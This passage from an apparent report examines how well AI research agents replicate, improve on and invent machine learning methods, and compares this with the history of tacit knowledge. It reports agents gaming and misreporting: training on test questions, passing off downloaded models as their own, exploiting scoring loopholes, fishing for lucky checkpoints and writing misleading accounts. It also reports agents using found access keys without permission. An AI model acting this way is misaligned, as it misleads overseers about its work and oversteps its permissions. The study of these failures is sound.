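The age of the papers may also explain some of the gap. A test is contaminated if its answers were in the training data of the model being tested. PaperBench's papers date from 2024, so the papers, their code and discussions of both had been online for a long time when Qwen trained its 2026 model. PaperBench's rules block certain websites, but a model may already have learned their contents in training. None of these studies measured how much contamination raises scores. Contamination can't explain the whole gap, because all four agents in RECLAIM came out after its papers did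 and may have trained on them too. In RECLAIM, contamination would mostly inflate scores on papers with released code, since the others had no official code to learn.

Contamination, where an agent's training data already includes the paper or its code, spoils a test of whether the agent can build something from a paper it has never seen. An agent that rebuilds a method partly from memory is still using published work, but it can't rely on memory for papers published after its training, which are the ones a research agent would most need to read to keep up with the field.

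The agents differed too. RECLAIM left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, and it ran its four agents in a deliberately plain scaffold. Nadgir and colleagues' results with GPT-5.4 show how much the scaffold alone can affect performance. Unlike RECLAIM agents, PaperBench agents also had the authors' clarifications. The best current agents would probably beat 15% on papers without code, perhaps by a lot. But GPT-6 Astra's 14% on PaperBenchX and 40.1% on three PaperBench papers are reasons to doubt that they would come close to 93%.

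### What released code adds

RECLAIM's success rates suggest that releasing code more than doubles an agent's chance of reproducing a result. However, the papers with code were different from those without it, which weakens the comparison. Papers that came with weights were also easier to reproduce, because the agent often only had to test a finished model. AutoExperiment avoids this problem by removing code from the same four papers, and its results also suggest that having code helps.

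Code from one paper also helps agents replicate others. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) describes a library that automatically collects techniques and working code from papers related to the one an agent is trying to replicate. The library excluded the target paper's own code. On five PaperBench papers, scored with Code-Dev, it raised the average score of one agent running o3-mini from 42.3% to 53.2%. When the researchers removed only the code from the library, the score fell to 48.7%. Removing the paper overviews or the technique descriptions lowered the score less. The library's effect ranged from a gain of more than 20 points on one paper to slight losses on others, and the models tested are now old. The researchers also found that code that looked relevant but wasn't could mislead the agent.

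Whether each further paper speeds automation may depend partly on whether its code is released. If the two researchers release the code for their skipping rule, an agent can use it to rebuild the rule, and may also reuse the part that scores passages in a very different project. A paper without code helps much less with either task. Customs about releasing code may therefore affect what today's agents can do more than the custom of posting papers does. It is unclear how long this will last, because writing the missing code is also the ability that has improved fastest in agents.

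### Using known methods without a paper to follow

A replication task specifies which method to build, but in ordinary engineering the agent has to choose from everything it has read or can find. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with post-training. Each agent received a small model that had only been pretrained, a benchmark on which to improve it, one H100 for ten hours, and internet access, but no code, data or suggested method. Post-training methods are well known and widely published, so the test comes close to measuring whether an agent can put published research to use.

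In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to make Google's Gemma-3-4B better at writing short programs. The agent searched the web for a suitable dataset, wrote a training script and added a filter to keep the test problems out of the training data. Its first training run timed out after more than five hours, so it cut the data from about 200,000 examples to 20,000. It also fixed a missing file that stopped Gemma from loading, then trained again. After nine hours and twenty minutes, Gemma's score had risen from 0% to 37.3%.

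The best agent in March 2026, running Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2% across four small models and seven benchmarks. The untrained models scored 7.5%, and the versions their developers had post-trained scored 51.1%. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised the untrained models' score to 18.1%, so a better prompt alone could provide most of the best agent's gain.

Agents did better when the target was narrow. One trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of calling software tools correctly. Google's own version scored 67%, though Google was building a model for general use, while the agent was training for one test. The agents barely improved the models on creative writing and competition mathematics.

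Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by downloading a finished model and submitting it as their own. Some also used access keys they had found to generate training data without permission. An AI judge checked every run and gave any run it caught cheating the untrained model's score. If an agent cheated while working on a company's real model, the model's score could rise without the model improving.

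Scores have risen since. *TrainExplorer* (2026), published in November, reports results for three of the four models. GPT-5.6 Sol, in Codex, raised Qwen3-4B's average score from 4.5% to 36.5%, closing about four-fifths of the gap to the official version's 44.8%. In March the best agent had closed a little over a third of the gap, but that figure was an average across all four models, so comparing the two gives only a rough measure of progress. GPT-5.6 Sol's version of Qwen3-4B beat the official one at calling tools (93.5% to 84%) but was still far behind in creative writing (13.6% to 49.2%).

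Better models explain only part of the gains. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several systems that raised scores by structuring the agent's work more, for example by making it plan, prepare data, train and evaluate in separate steps or by keeping a record of what earlier attempts had shown. RSI-Dojo itself instead generates large numbers of post-training tasks for agents to practise on. The designers of these systems publish them, so the public record now includes advice on how to build better research agents.

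### From replication to new research

A successful replication shows that an agent can read about a method, then build, debug and run it. These steps take most of the time in an ordinary project. PostTrainBench adds some evidence that agents can also pick suitable known methods on their own when the goal is narrow and easy to measure.

But anyone who replicates a paper starts with information that a researcher with a new idea doesn't have, mainly that somebody has reported that the idea works. An agent that rebuilds the skipping rule and gets a worse model therefore has good reason to look for a mistake in its own code. If it had thought of the rule itself, the same result would look like evidence against the idea. An agent that builds only three in ten methods correctly would then discard most of its good ideas along with the bad ones, and it couldn't tell from its results that it had done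 so.

The paper also gives the agent numbers to check its results against. In RECLAIM, the most common mistake was to ignore those numbers when they were available. New research has no published answer, so a careful researcher has to devise other checks, such as first reproducing a known result with the same code or testing a case where the outcome is obvious. An agent that doesn't compare its results with published numbers will probably skip these harder checks too.

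Replication is also harder than original research in some ways. An agent trying to match a published number may have to guess settings that are missing from the paper, whereas an agent doing its own research can use any settings that work. A failure on RECLAIM therefore doesn't prove that the agent couldn't have found a useful result another way.

In its five-day run, Qwen reproduced the paper's results, then tested 18 ideas of its own over four rounds and beat the paper's method by 2.7 points on a 2024 mathematics contest. The contest has only 30 problems, so the gain is less than one problem on average, and the best of 18 attempts will often look better than it is. The paper had supplied the question, the method to improve on and a way to measure success. The agents that Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested were given only the question, and the reviewers rejected the agents' work.

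## What happens when agents are given or denied the idea

A replication test always gives the agent the idea. Testing agents on the same problem with and without the idea separates their ability to find an idea from their ability to execute it. Finding an idea means inventing something worth trying or realising that a known method fits the problem. Executing it means building it correctly and testing it well enough to learn whether it works.

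Suppose the skipping rule saves 20% of training compute when implemented well. If agents save 2% without the rule and 18% with it, they lacked the idea. If they save 2% without it and 5% with it, they mostly failed at execution. A test that only withholds the rule can't distinguish these cases, because agents would save 2% in both.

### A training race with and without hints

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on one machine with eight H100 chips. Between June 2024 and May 2025, entrants cut the time from 45 minutes to under three. Each record comes with its code, so anyone can see what changed. Some of the changes also helped with much larger models. The best known is Muon, a new optimizer (the part of a training program that adjusts the model's parameters at each step).

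Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, made 19 tasks from this history. In each one, the agent receives the code of one record and has up to 20 hours to match the speed of the next. Sometimes it gets no hint. Otherwise it gets a description of what the next entrant changed, written as pseudocode (program steps set out informally), as prose, as a short paper, or as a combination of these. Its score is the fraction of the speedup that it recovers:

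fraction recovered = (old time − agent's time) / (old time − record time)

Suppose the old record is 600 seconds, the next record is 480 seconds, and the agent gets the time down to 540. It has recovered (600 − 540) / (600 − 480) = 0.5 of the speedup. An agent that leaves the code unchanged scores 0, one that slows it down scores below 0, and one that beats the next record scores above 1.

Without a hint, no agent averaged more than 0.2. The table gives each model's average with hints, using whichever of five search methods worked best for it.

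| Model | Pseudocode | Prose | Short paper | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

Having the idea helped, but even o3-mini with all three hints recovered less than half of the speedup. Those hints fully described each change, so the shortfall came from implementation. o3-mini did much better with pseudocode, which is already close to a program, than with a short paper, the form of hint closest to what researchers publish. DeepSeek-R1 generally scored lower with a single hint than with none, apparently because it attempted complicated changes and introduced bugs.

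One record depended on FlexAttention, a software library that may have come out after the models' training data ended. The team added the library's own explanation to the prompt, with usage examples. Scores on that record fell slightly, from 0.10 to 0.06 for o3-mini and from 0.09 to 0.07 for DeepSeek-R1. These numbers are tiny, but they show that explaining a new technique to a model doesn't guarantee that the model can use it.

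In another experiment, o3-mini got all three hints but had to build each record on its own earlier code. It recovered about 60% of the first speedup, about 20% of the second and none of the third. It had recovered about 60% of the second speedup when it started from the human entrant's code. An AI system doing research without people would always face the harder condition, since it would have to build on its own work.

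These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of how current agents would perform. The models may also have seen some of the records in training, which would have made the tasks easier.

### The same race in 2026

Prime Intellect, a company that trains models and builds tools for research agents, has run much stronger agents on another track of the speedrun. Entrants on this track may change only the optimizer and related settings, and they try to reach the standard in as few training steps as possible, so the results can't be put on the same scale as those from the 19 tasks.

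In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 ran about 10,000 experiments over two weeks and could read other people's submissions. Opus got down to 2,930 training steps and GPT-5.5 to 2,950, both beating the human record of 2,990. Both entries used Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that another entrant had published. Opus found it only because staff had to restart the agent, which then fetched the latest submissions.

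The company also ran a version in which every idea had to pass a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the starting point. This is about as direct a comparison as exists between using other people's ideas and having to invent new ones, though each agent had only one trial. The check also ruled out recombining known methods, which is how people make many of their gains.

A later experiment, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, cut agents off from the internet. It covered 18 models in 153 runs, some lasting about eight days on eight chips. The agents started from a baseline of 3,290 steps and were told only that a better method existed. The best human result was 2,600 steps, and Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726. By the same formula, with steps in place of seconds, Fable 5 recovered (3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) = 564/690, or about 82% of the gap. Claude Opus 5 recovered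 54% and GPT-5.5 recovered 8%. These figures are from each model's best run, and Prime Intellect gave more time to promising runs. After one day, Fable 5 had recovered 41%.

No run produced a fundamentally new method, and the components of the winning methods all resembled published ones. The models had no internet access, so they must have remembered these ideas from training or worked them out again. Either way, they came up with suitable methods when given only a problem, which is what an agent must do if published ideas are to be enough. The problem was favourable, though, because people have written so much about it.

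Nearly every model found the same winning ideas, but they differed in how they ran experiments. Weaker models dropped an idea after a single run or took a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice discarded a useful technique because of its own bugs. Stronger models repeated tests with borderline results and retried failed ideas after changing something else. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it started testing pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together.

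Prime Intellect had also given the agents a slightly wrong estimate of how much results vary by chance. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the variation itself instead of trusting the estimate, and most of those runs finished near the top. Agents would not have learned to do this from published ideas about optimizers.

GPT-5.5 got down to 2,950 steps with access to other people's recent submissions, but only to 3,234 without it. This suggests that reading recent work helped a great deal, although the two experiments also differed in other ways. The spring agents ran far more trials, and the staff stepped in about 100 times.

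### Rediscovering a published training method

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, built InnovationEval to test whether an agent can come up with a method as good as a recent one it has never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the first results. The method to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training technique from January 2026. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model learns little more than whether its attempt succeeded. In SDPO, the model also reads feedback on the attempt, such as an error message, and makes new predictions using that feedback. It is then trained to make those better predictions without the feedback.

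Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 GPU-hours, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access. Fable 5's method produced no improvement, while GPT-5.6 Sol achieved a small one, apparently by copying earlier methods it had access to. On a generous reading, its method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar training time and counted only the part of the method that the task allowed, the figure fell to 15%.

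Both agents described their work misleadingly. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs, which could make a useless method look better by luck. In the transcripts, both recognised that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 said its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also presented borrowed or ineffective techniques as new. A person would therefore have to check every result, which would use up some of the time the agent saves. An agent working without people would base its next project on results that were partly due to luck.

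While Epoch was preparing the results, OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Both models showed signs of having memorised the paper's details, but neither matched its result. GPT-6 Astra scored highest of all the models by rebuilding part of SDPO. It didn't mention SDPO in its account, although it had searched the starting code for the name. Fable 5.1 also began to build SDPO, but gave up on the idea after several experiments with its own version went badly, even though the paper had reported success.

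Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. That agent didn't need to find the idea or remember its details, but it still failed to match SDPO. So execution held the agents back even when they had the idea. It's unclear from the unaided runs how much of their shortfall also came from execution.

These results all concern one method, SDPO, which is a high standard for comparison. SDPO worked, and many research projects don't produce anything comparable. Owen and Bye also say that recent models score far better on the task than models from a year earlier would have.

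### Questions from unpublished papers

InnovationEval gave agents a score to raise, while the two projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gave them only a question. The team calls this a shadow evaluation because the agent shadows a study its graders have already carried out. Each agent had $3,000 to spend on its model over six days, plus a budget for chips.

The reviewers gave the paper about personas a 2 ("reject") and the paper about detecting changed data a 1 ("strong reject") on a scale from 1 to 6. The personas paper got its highest mark for originality, 3 out of 4, and got 1 out of 4 for clarity. Both reviewers said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled the ones the reviewers had started with.

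The team read the agents' logs and identified five recurring failures:

- **Poor judgement of quality.** The agents' own AI reviewers mostly gave a "weak reject" to work that the experts rejected outright, so the agents thought they were closer to a good paper than they were.
- **Little creativity when a plan failed.** The agents narrowed their claims instead of designing a stronger experiment.
- **Failure to start again.** The agent working on changed data tried six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours. It had 110 hours left, but never tried another kind of solution. It wrote a paper arguing that none existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.
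- **Poor use of time and money.** The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five.
- **Drifting from instructions.** Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, which would have led NeurIPS to reject them without review.

Most of these failures came after the agents had found a reasonable idea but before they had tested it properly, and writing code wasn't the obstacle. Of the 11 collaborators, 9 had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, which didn't happen. The grades surprised the collaborators less, as their median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance.

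The team repeated the project on changed data with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to see whether the model or scaffold explained the result. This agent had the opposite budget problem, spending all $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It improved on the earlier attempt by testing its ideas on data that had changed in the real world, but its experiments were still too small and it made no new contribution.

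Unlike the agents in InnovationEval, which made their results look better than they were, the agents in the main shadow evaluations dropped their more marketable claims and reported that the experiments had failed. One possible reason is that they had no single score to raise by repeating runs.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* comes from a team whose leaders are sceptical that runaway self-improvement is near. The paper acknowledges that they are known for this view and that it could affect how they run such a study. They recruited collaborators who disagree with them and released the reviews, which makes the conclusions easier to check.

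### Starting from a published result

At first sight, *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite. Its system of cooperating agents tried to improve on 107 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and beat the published result on 86 of them. The mean gain was 25.2% but the median was 7.7%, so a minority of large gains pulled up the mean.

The system starts with a paper's problem and code. It lists the weaknesses of the published method, proposes ways to fix them and ranks these by novelty. It then reruns the published method on part of the data and tests its own ideas on the same part. Ideas that do well go on to the full benchmark, and the system uses its records of successes and failures to propose more. Once it has a winning method, it removes components one at a time to see which matter, writes a paper, and runs extra experiments when an AI reviewer objects.

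One of the published methods, which makes a language model forget chosen material, scored 0.705 overall on a standard test. The system's first improved version scored 0.897. When the AI reviewer judged this insufficient, the system changed the method again and reached 0.916.

People have already given an agent that starts this way a question, a method to improve on and a way to measure success, as in Qwen's five-day run. Here they have also written working code, and the agent can fall back on the published method if an idea fails. With the skipping paper, it would start with the rule, the code and the 20% saving. It might discover that loosening the thresholds as training goes on raises the saving to 23%, but it would never have had to ask whether models need to train on all of their text. An agent in a shadow evaluation has to make choices like that for itself, and it has no metric to show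 when it is getting close.

ScientistTwo is therefore better evidence for the claim that publication speeds up research than for the claim that agents can do research alone. Every paper published with code gives such a system another starting point. How much this speeds up AI progress depends on how much of that progress consists of improving on known scores. The shadow evaluation team expects agents to bring quick gains in areas like efficiency, where success is easy to check, but doubts that these gains will lead to broad self-improvement.

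The system probably had fewer good ideas than its 86 successes suggest. It tried several ideas on each problem and chose the best by its results on the same benchmark, so luck may account for part of the gain. Simple tuning can also improve results considerably. AutoSOTA, an earlier system, adjusts existing code, often just a few lines of settings. On the four ICLR papers that allow a direct comparison, AutoSOTA's median gain was 5.0% and ScientistTwo's was 2.2%. On 33 NeurIPS papers, though, ScientistTwo was ahead, 7.0% to 3.7%.

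No human experts graded the system's papers. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI tool that the system had not used to improve its drafts, accepted 72.1% of the papers. That tool was also the most lenient AI reviewer in the shadow evaluations, where it recommended accepting early drafts of papers that the experts later rejected. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that human reviewers have found fabricated or unsupported claims in AI-written papers that had passed automated review. In *MLRC-Bench*, an older benchmark built from seven research competitions, AI judges' ratings of a method's innovativeness didn't match its performance.

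The measured improvements are more convincing than the reviews. Nam and colleagues reran the code from 49 of the papers and got the reported scores every time.

### Adapting known methods and inventing new ones

Beating a published result doesn't require a new idea. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied what agents rely on when they improve something. They gave seven models the same 36 tasks, such as speeding up a program or improving a small model. Each task came with working but deliberately weak code and a time limit of 2 to 12 hours. They kept each model's best of three attempts at each task, for a total of 252 solutions.

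The largest group, 111 solutions, added several known techniques to a standard approach. Another 16 exploited a loophole in the scoring. Only three counted as novel, and even those used familiar parts in an unusual way. Kimi K2.7-Code, for example, predicted the next frame of a video by estimating how things were moving, shifting the current frame to match and correcting the remaining errors. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well models choose experiments, similarly found no invented ideas among about 1,600 experiments from models' best runs.

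The count of three may be too low, because Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the solutions first and people checked only the ones it had marked as novel. The tasks also rewarded high scores rather than originality, so an agent had no reason to invent something if a known technique would do. A good engineer with twelve hours would probably use known techniques too. If Clark is right that most AI research resembles building with Lego, agents that mostly recombine existing techniques could still do a lot of it.

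Li and colleagues also scored parts of the process separately. All seven models scored between 0.88 and 0.97 out of 1 on execution, but only between 0.47 and 0.61 on "solution framing", which measures how early and how far a run's best score rises. The execution score checks only whether code runs and gives correct output, so an agent that built SDPO with a subtle mistake could score well on execution and still score poorly on framing because its results were poor. The low framing scores therefore may not mean that agents have trouble finding ideas, an interpretation that is hard to reconcile with the runs in which agents had the SDPO paper.

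The same study tested how much agents gain from their own notes. The team stopped runs halfway and restarted the agents with the same code but no memory, notes or comments. For six of the seven models, the next version was worse on average than when the agent kept its notes. The notes had helped agents avoid dead ends and reuse settings that worked. Lessons that GLM-5.2 had written after one task also helped it on others, but they didn't help LongCat-2.0.

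*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to test invention more directly. Each of its 140 tasks gives the agent working code for at least three strong human-designed methods, including the best one the team could reproduce. The agent has to improve on them by changing one component, such as the optimizer, and can't succeed by making the model bigger or altering the test. The agent has no web search. On each measure, the worst human method scores 0 and the best scores 0.5.

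The improvement also has to hold in at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes. The benchmark combines the scores from these settings with a geometric mean, which gives a lower result than an ordinary average when a method works in only some of them. For example, scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.43 but a geometric mean of 0.33.

Remembering a published method helps little on this test, because the agent is already given the strongest ones. The agents were far from reliably beating the human methods, and they were better at tuning methods than at inventing them. Experts who read their solutions found that new mechanisms were rare and often poorly justified. Giving the agents more attempts, computing power or background material was not enough on its own to solve the problem. So if an agent already has the best published methods for a task, giving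 it more to read may not help much.

ScientistTwo's results may differ from those of MLS-Bench for several reasons. ScientistTwo used newer models than the ones behind the main MLS-Bench results, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. It also had a more elaborate scaffold and wasn't limited to changing one small component.

*ResearchGym* (2026) sets a task that falls between improving a paper and answering an open question. It removes the method from a published paper and gives the agent the research goal, the data, the measures and the table of results, with an empty row for the agent's method in place of the paper's own. For the skipping paper, the agent would know how much rival methods save and that the goal is to save more, but it would have to come up with the rule or something better. Contamination would spoil the design, because a model that had seen the paper in training could recall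 the method instead of devising one.

### What each test can detect

A test can identify the cause of a failure only if its design rules out the alternatives.

| What the agent starts with | Where researchers have used this | What a poor result can mean |
|---|---|---|
| A research question | Shadow evaluations | It didn't find a good approach, or tested one badly |
| A baseline and a score to raise | InnovationEval; the speedrun without hints | It didn't find a good idea, or executed one badly |
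| The same, plus the idea | InnovationEval with the paper; the speedrun with hints | It executed the idea badly |
| A published method and its code | Attempts to improve on accepted papers | It didn't find an improvement, or executed one badly |

Only the speedrunning benchmark and InnovationEval test agents on the same problem with and without the idea. In the speedrunning benchmark, o3-mini recovered at most 0.20 of the speedup without hints and 0.46 with all of them, so it still missed more than half of the speedup because of poor execution. InnovationEval's runs with the paper suggest that poor execution also limits much stronger models. Logs from the shadow evaluations and the 2026 speedrun also show that agents often had reasonable ideas but tested them badly.

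Agents may also be short of ideas. Prime Intellect's agents made no gains when they had to be original, and executing a borrowed technique better would not have made it original.

None of these tests took away the published literature. The agents that had never seen SDPO had still learned from thousands of earlier papers about training models, so withholding SDPO tests what one more paper adds to what they already knew. To test whether AI research agents need the published literature at all, developers would have to train models without much of it.

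Most of the evidence also comes from small samples and from models that are no longer the newest. InnovationEval covers one method, and the shadow evaluations cover two papers. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* warns against reading much into the limits agents show in such tests, since a new model or a better system around the same model can remove them. It cites MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions, where the top result rose from 17% in late 2024 to 64% by February 2026. The difference between GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 on the speedrun is another reason to expect change, as is the effect of the scaffold. Kimi K3 recovered 46% of the gap in its own scaffold and 52% in Prime Intellect's.

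Even Fable 5's results may understate what its developer, Anthropic, can do. According to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the company deliberately limited the model's abilities at frontier AI research. The shadow evaluation team planned further tests of Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a larger set of papers.

Repeating InnovationEval with GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 is harder, because their training data already includes SDPO. Researchers would have to choose another idea that isn't in that data, and if the new models do better, it may be because that idea was easier to find.

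## What practitioners know that papers leave out

Claude Fable 5 had the full text of the SDPO paper but failed to match its result. The agent may have run the experiments badly, or the paper may have left out things its authors knew. Sociologists of science have argued for decades that written accounts of research usually omit some of what the researchers know.

The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, based on his observation that people can know more than they can tell. The usual example is riding a bicycle. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that most riders can't explain how they do it, and that nobody teaches a child to ride with a long list of instructions. If AI research depends on know-how like this, an AI system could read every paper and still be unable to do the work. Histories of a laser and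 of the atomic bomb give some idea of how far written instructions have taken people in other fields.

### A laser that nobody could build from articles

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that worked at ordinary air pressure. The equipment cost no more than about £2,000, and someone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days. For *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and at five in North America that had helped pass the technique to Britain. Several had tried to build one from written sources alone, but none had succeeded. The groups that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had hired somebody from one.

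In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins described one of the missing details. The wire from a large capacitor, which stores electric charge, to the laser's top electrode had to be short, because a long wire slows sudden changes in current. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the heavy capacitor near the electrode. People working from a circuit diagram, which doesn't give wire lengths, naturally put the capacitor on the bench, so the wire was too long and their lasers didn't work. Even laboratories with working lasers didn't fully understand which details mattered, so they couldn't have listed them all for a visitor.

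Instructions could also be stricter than necessary. One laboratory passed on equations for the curved shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be cut very precisely. A British group found this impossible. But another British laboratory had filed the shapes roughly by hand, an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that the laboratories could have saved about six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

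Scientists withheld some of this knowledge deliberately. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to show that you have done something, but never enough for anyone else to do it. Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Collins's study is therefore good evidence that the articles of the time were not enough to build a laser from, but weaker evidence that no article could have been. While he was writing, a much fuller article appeared, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. Scientists at an American university set out to build a laser from it, but they began by phoning the authors.

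### Copying the atomic bomb

Nuclear weapons are a harder case, because governments had strong reasons to copy them and large budgets. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* covers this history in a chapter based on his work with Spinardi. In April 1943, new recruits to the Los Alamos laboratory heard five lectures that already contained the essential idea of the bomb. The physicist Eugene Wigner thought that building one would be easy once the laboratory had enough plutonium. The first plan for the laboratory called for 18 physicists and 20 assistants, but less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000. Much of the extra work was engineering, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles and making a shell of them detonate at every point almost simultaneously.

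In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who was spying for the Soviet Union, handed over a detailed diagram and description of the American atomic bomb. Soviet scientists decided to copy the design, which took them four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet project, said that Fuchs's information did little to reduce the experimental work and that the Soviet team had to repeat all the same calculations and tests. But the Soviet Union also had to build an industry to produce plutonium, so missing know-how accounts for only part of the four years.

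MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American weapons designers about their work in the 1980s. The designers had programs of up to a million lines for simulating explosions, but they counted a prediction as pretty good if it came within 25% of the measured result. They relied on experience to judge which parts of a program to trust. A new designer needed about five years to become useful. One designer had tried to put all of this into a secret textbook but gave up because it was "too dynamic".

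MacKenzie also gives reasons for doubt. Some of this testimony came from people fighting a ban on nuclear tests, who had an interest in saying that documents and computers couldn't replace tests and experienced designers. They had also worked mostly on advanced designs, and simpler ones leave more room for error. Outside the United States, every country's first test seems to have worked, mostly without much personal contact with an earlier team. So people can recreate tacit knowledge by trial and error, and in AI research the expense of doing so depends on how much each trial costs.

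### How much of this applies to software

Machine learning differs from both cases because programmers can copy their work exactly, as if the laser's builders could have sent out perfect copies of the laser. A released training program includes every setting, even those its authors never realised were important, and running it takes no manual skill.

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) divides tacit knowledge into five kinds. Its example is a Russian measurement of how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating. Western laboratories matched the measurement only about 20 years later, after a Russian physicist spent two separate weeks working with a group in Glasgow. The last column of the table below applies the five kinds to the invented skipping paper.

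| Kind of knowledge | Why the reader doesn't get it | Example from the skipping project |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The expert keeps it back, or the article has no room for it | The researchers don't release their script for spotting junk |
| Mismatched salience | Expert and reader pay attention to different things, so the reader doesn't know what to ask | They don't mention that they cleaned the text first |
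| Ostensive | The expert has to point to it or demonstrate it | They can tell from the shape of a graph that a run is going wrong |
| Unrecognised | The expert doesn't know that it matters | Their program happens to shuffle the text in a way that the rule depends on |
| Uncognised | The expert has the ability but doesn't know how it works | One of them has a feel for which good results to distrust |

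The researchers haven't written up the script or the cleaning step, but they could describe both in an email. Releasing the code would also pass on the shuffling, even though nobody had noticed it. The graphs would be harder to explain in words, but the researchers could publish a few hundred of them with labels. Only the feel for suspicious results would be really hard to write down.

Collins's own example of an uncognised ability is speaking one's native language, which people do without knowing how they produce acceptable sentences. He wrote that such abilities pass from person to person only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. Language models have since learned to produce acceptable sentences from text. So a model can learn an ability that nobody can set out as instructions, if it has enough examples of people using it. This is the best reply to the claim that models can't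 do AI research because it depends on tacit knowledge. But the web contains trillions of words of fluent language and very few records of researchers deciding to distrust a result.

Just knowing that a method works can help too. A physicist told Collins that starting one common type of laser takes so much patience that nobody would believe it could work unless they already knew it did. Claude Fable 5.1 probably knew that SDPO works, but gave up on it anyway.

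### Replicating 255 papers without the code

The best direct evidence about machine learning papers is *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019). Between 2012 and 2017, Raff tried to rebuild the methods of 255 papers published since 1984 without looking at the original code. He generally counted a paper as replicated if he could confirm at least 75% of its claims with his own code, and 162 papers (63.5%) met that standard.

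He then compared 26 features of the papers he had replicated with those of the papers he hadn't. The strongest predictor was readability, which he measured by how many times he had to read a paper before he had a nearly complete implementation. He replicated every paper that needed only one reading. He also did better when authors gave their settings, or explained how they had chosen them, and when papers had more tables and fewer equations. Tables may have helped because they gave him exact numbers to check his results against. Whether the authors had released code made no significant difference, but he never used the code.

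Raff replicated papers far more often when their authors answered his questions. He wrote to authors about 50 papers, and replicated 22 of the 26 for which he got an answer and one of the 24 for which he didn't. He seems to have written mostly about papers that were giving him trouble, since he replicated 46% of those 50 and 68% of the rest. The answers may not explain the whole difference, because authors who reply may also write better papers, and Raff suggests that a reply may have encouraged him to keep trying. Still, the difference is very large, and if the answers caused much of it, much of the missing knowledge was merely unwritten, since authors could put what he needed into an email and could presumably have put it into the paper.

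Some details that papers leave out are already online. *The Unwritten Half of Scientific Research*, an essay by a self-described beginner in the field, mentions a method that depended on an extra ranking step. Neither the method's paper nor its code included the step, but the writer found it in a GitHub discussion, where an agent with a search tool could find it too.

Raff was the only person doing the replications, so the results partly reflect his own skills and interests. Many of the papers he chose early on covered well-known methods that lecture notes also explained, which probably raised his success rate. He could also take his time, and one paper took him four and a half years on and off. RECLAIM's agents had days, and none reproduced more than 15% of the results that came without code. The two studies used different papers and rules, but the gap between their results suggests that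 a skilled person with time can recover much of what a paper omits, and that the agents often couldn't.

Raff had access to a computing cluster (many machines working together) but never replicated a paper that needed one. He suspected that either the available software was inadequate or the papers lacked details about the cluster setup, but he couldn't tell which.

### What a large training run adds

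Training a large language model takes a cluster of hundreds or thousands of chips running for weeks, and problems appear that don't occur in small experiments.

- **Hardware faults.** A chip or a cable fails, or merely slows down, and somebody has to work out which one is holding up all the others.
- **Instabilities.** The model's error suddenly shoots up. The team has to decide whether to wait, return to an earlier saved copy or change a setting.
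- **Settings that change with scale.** A learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the model, may suit a small model but make a large one unstable.
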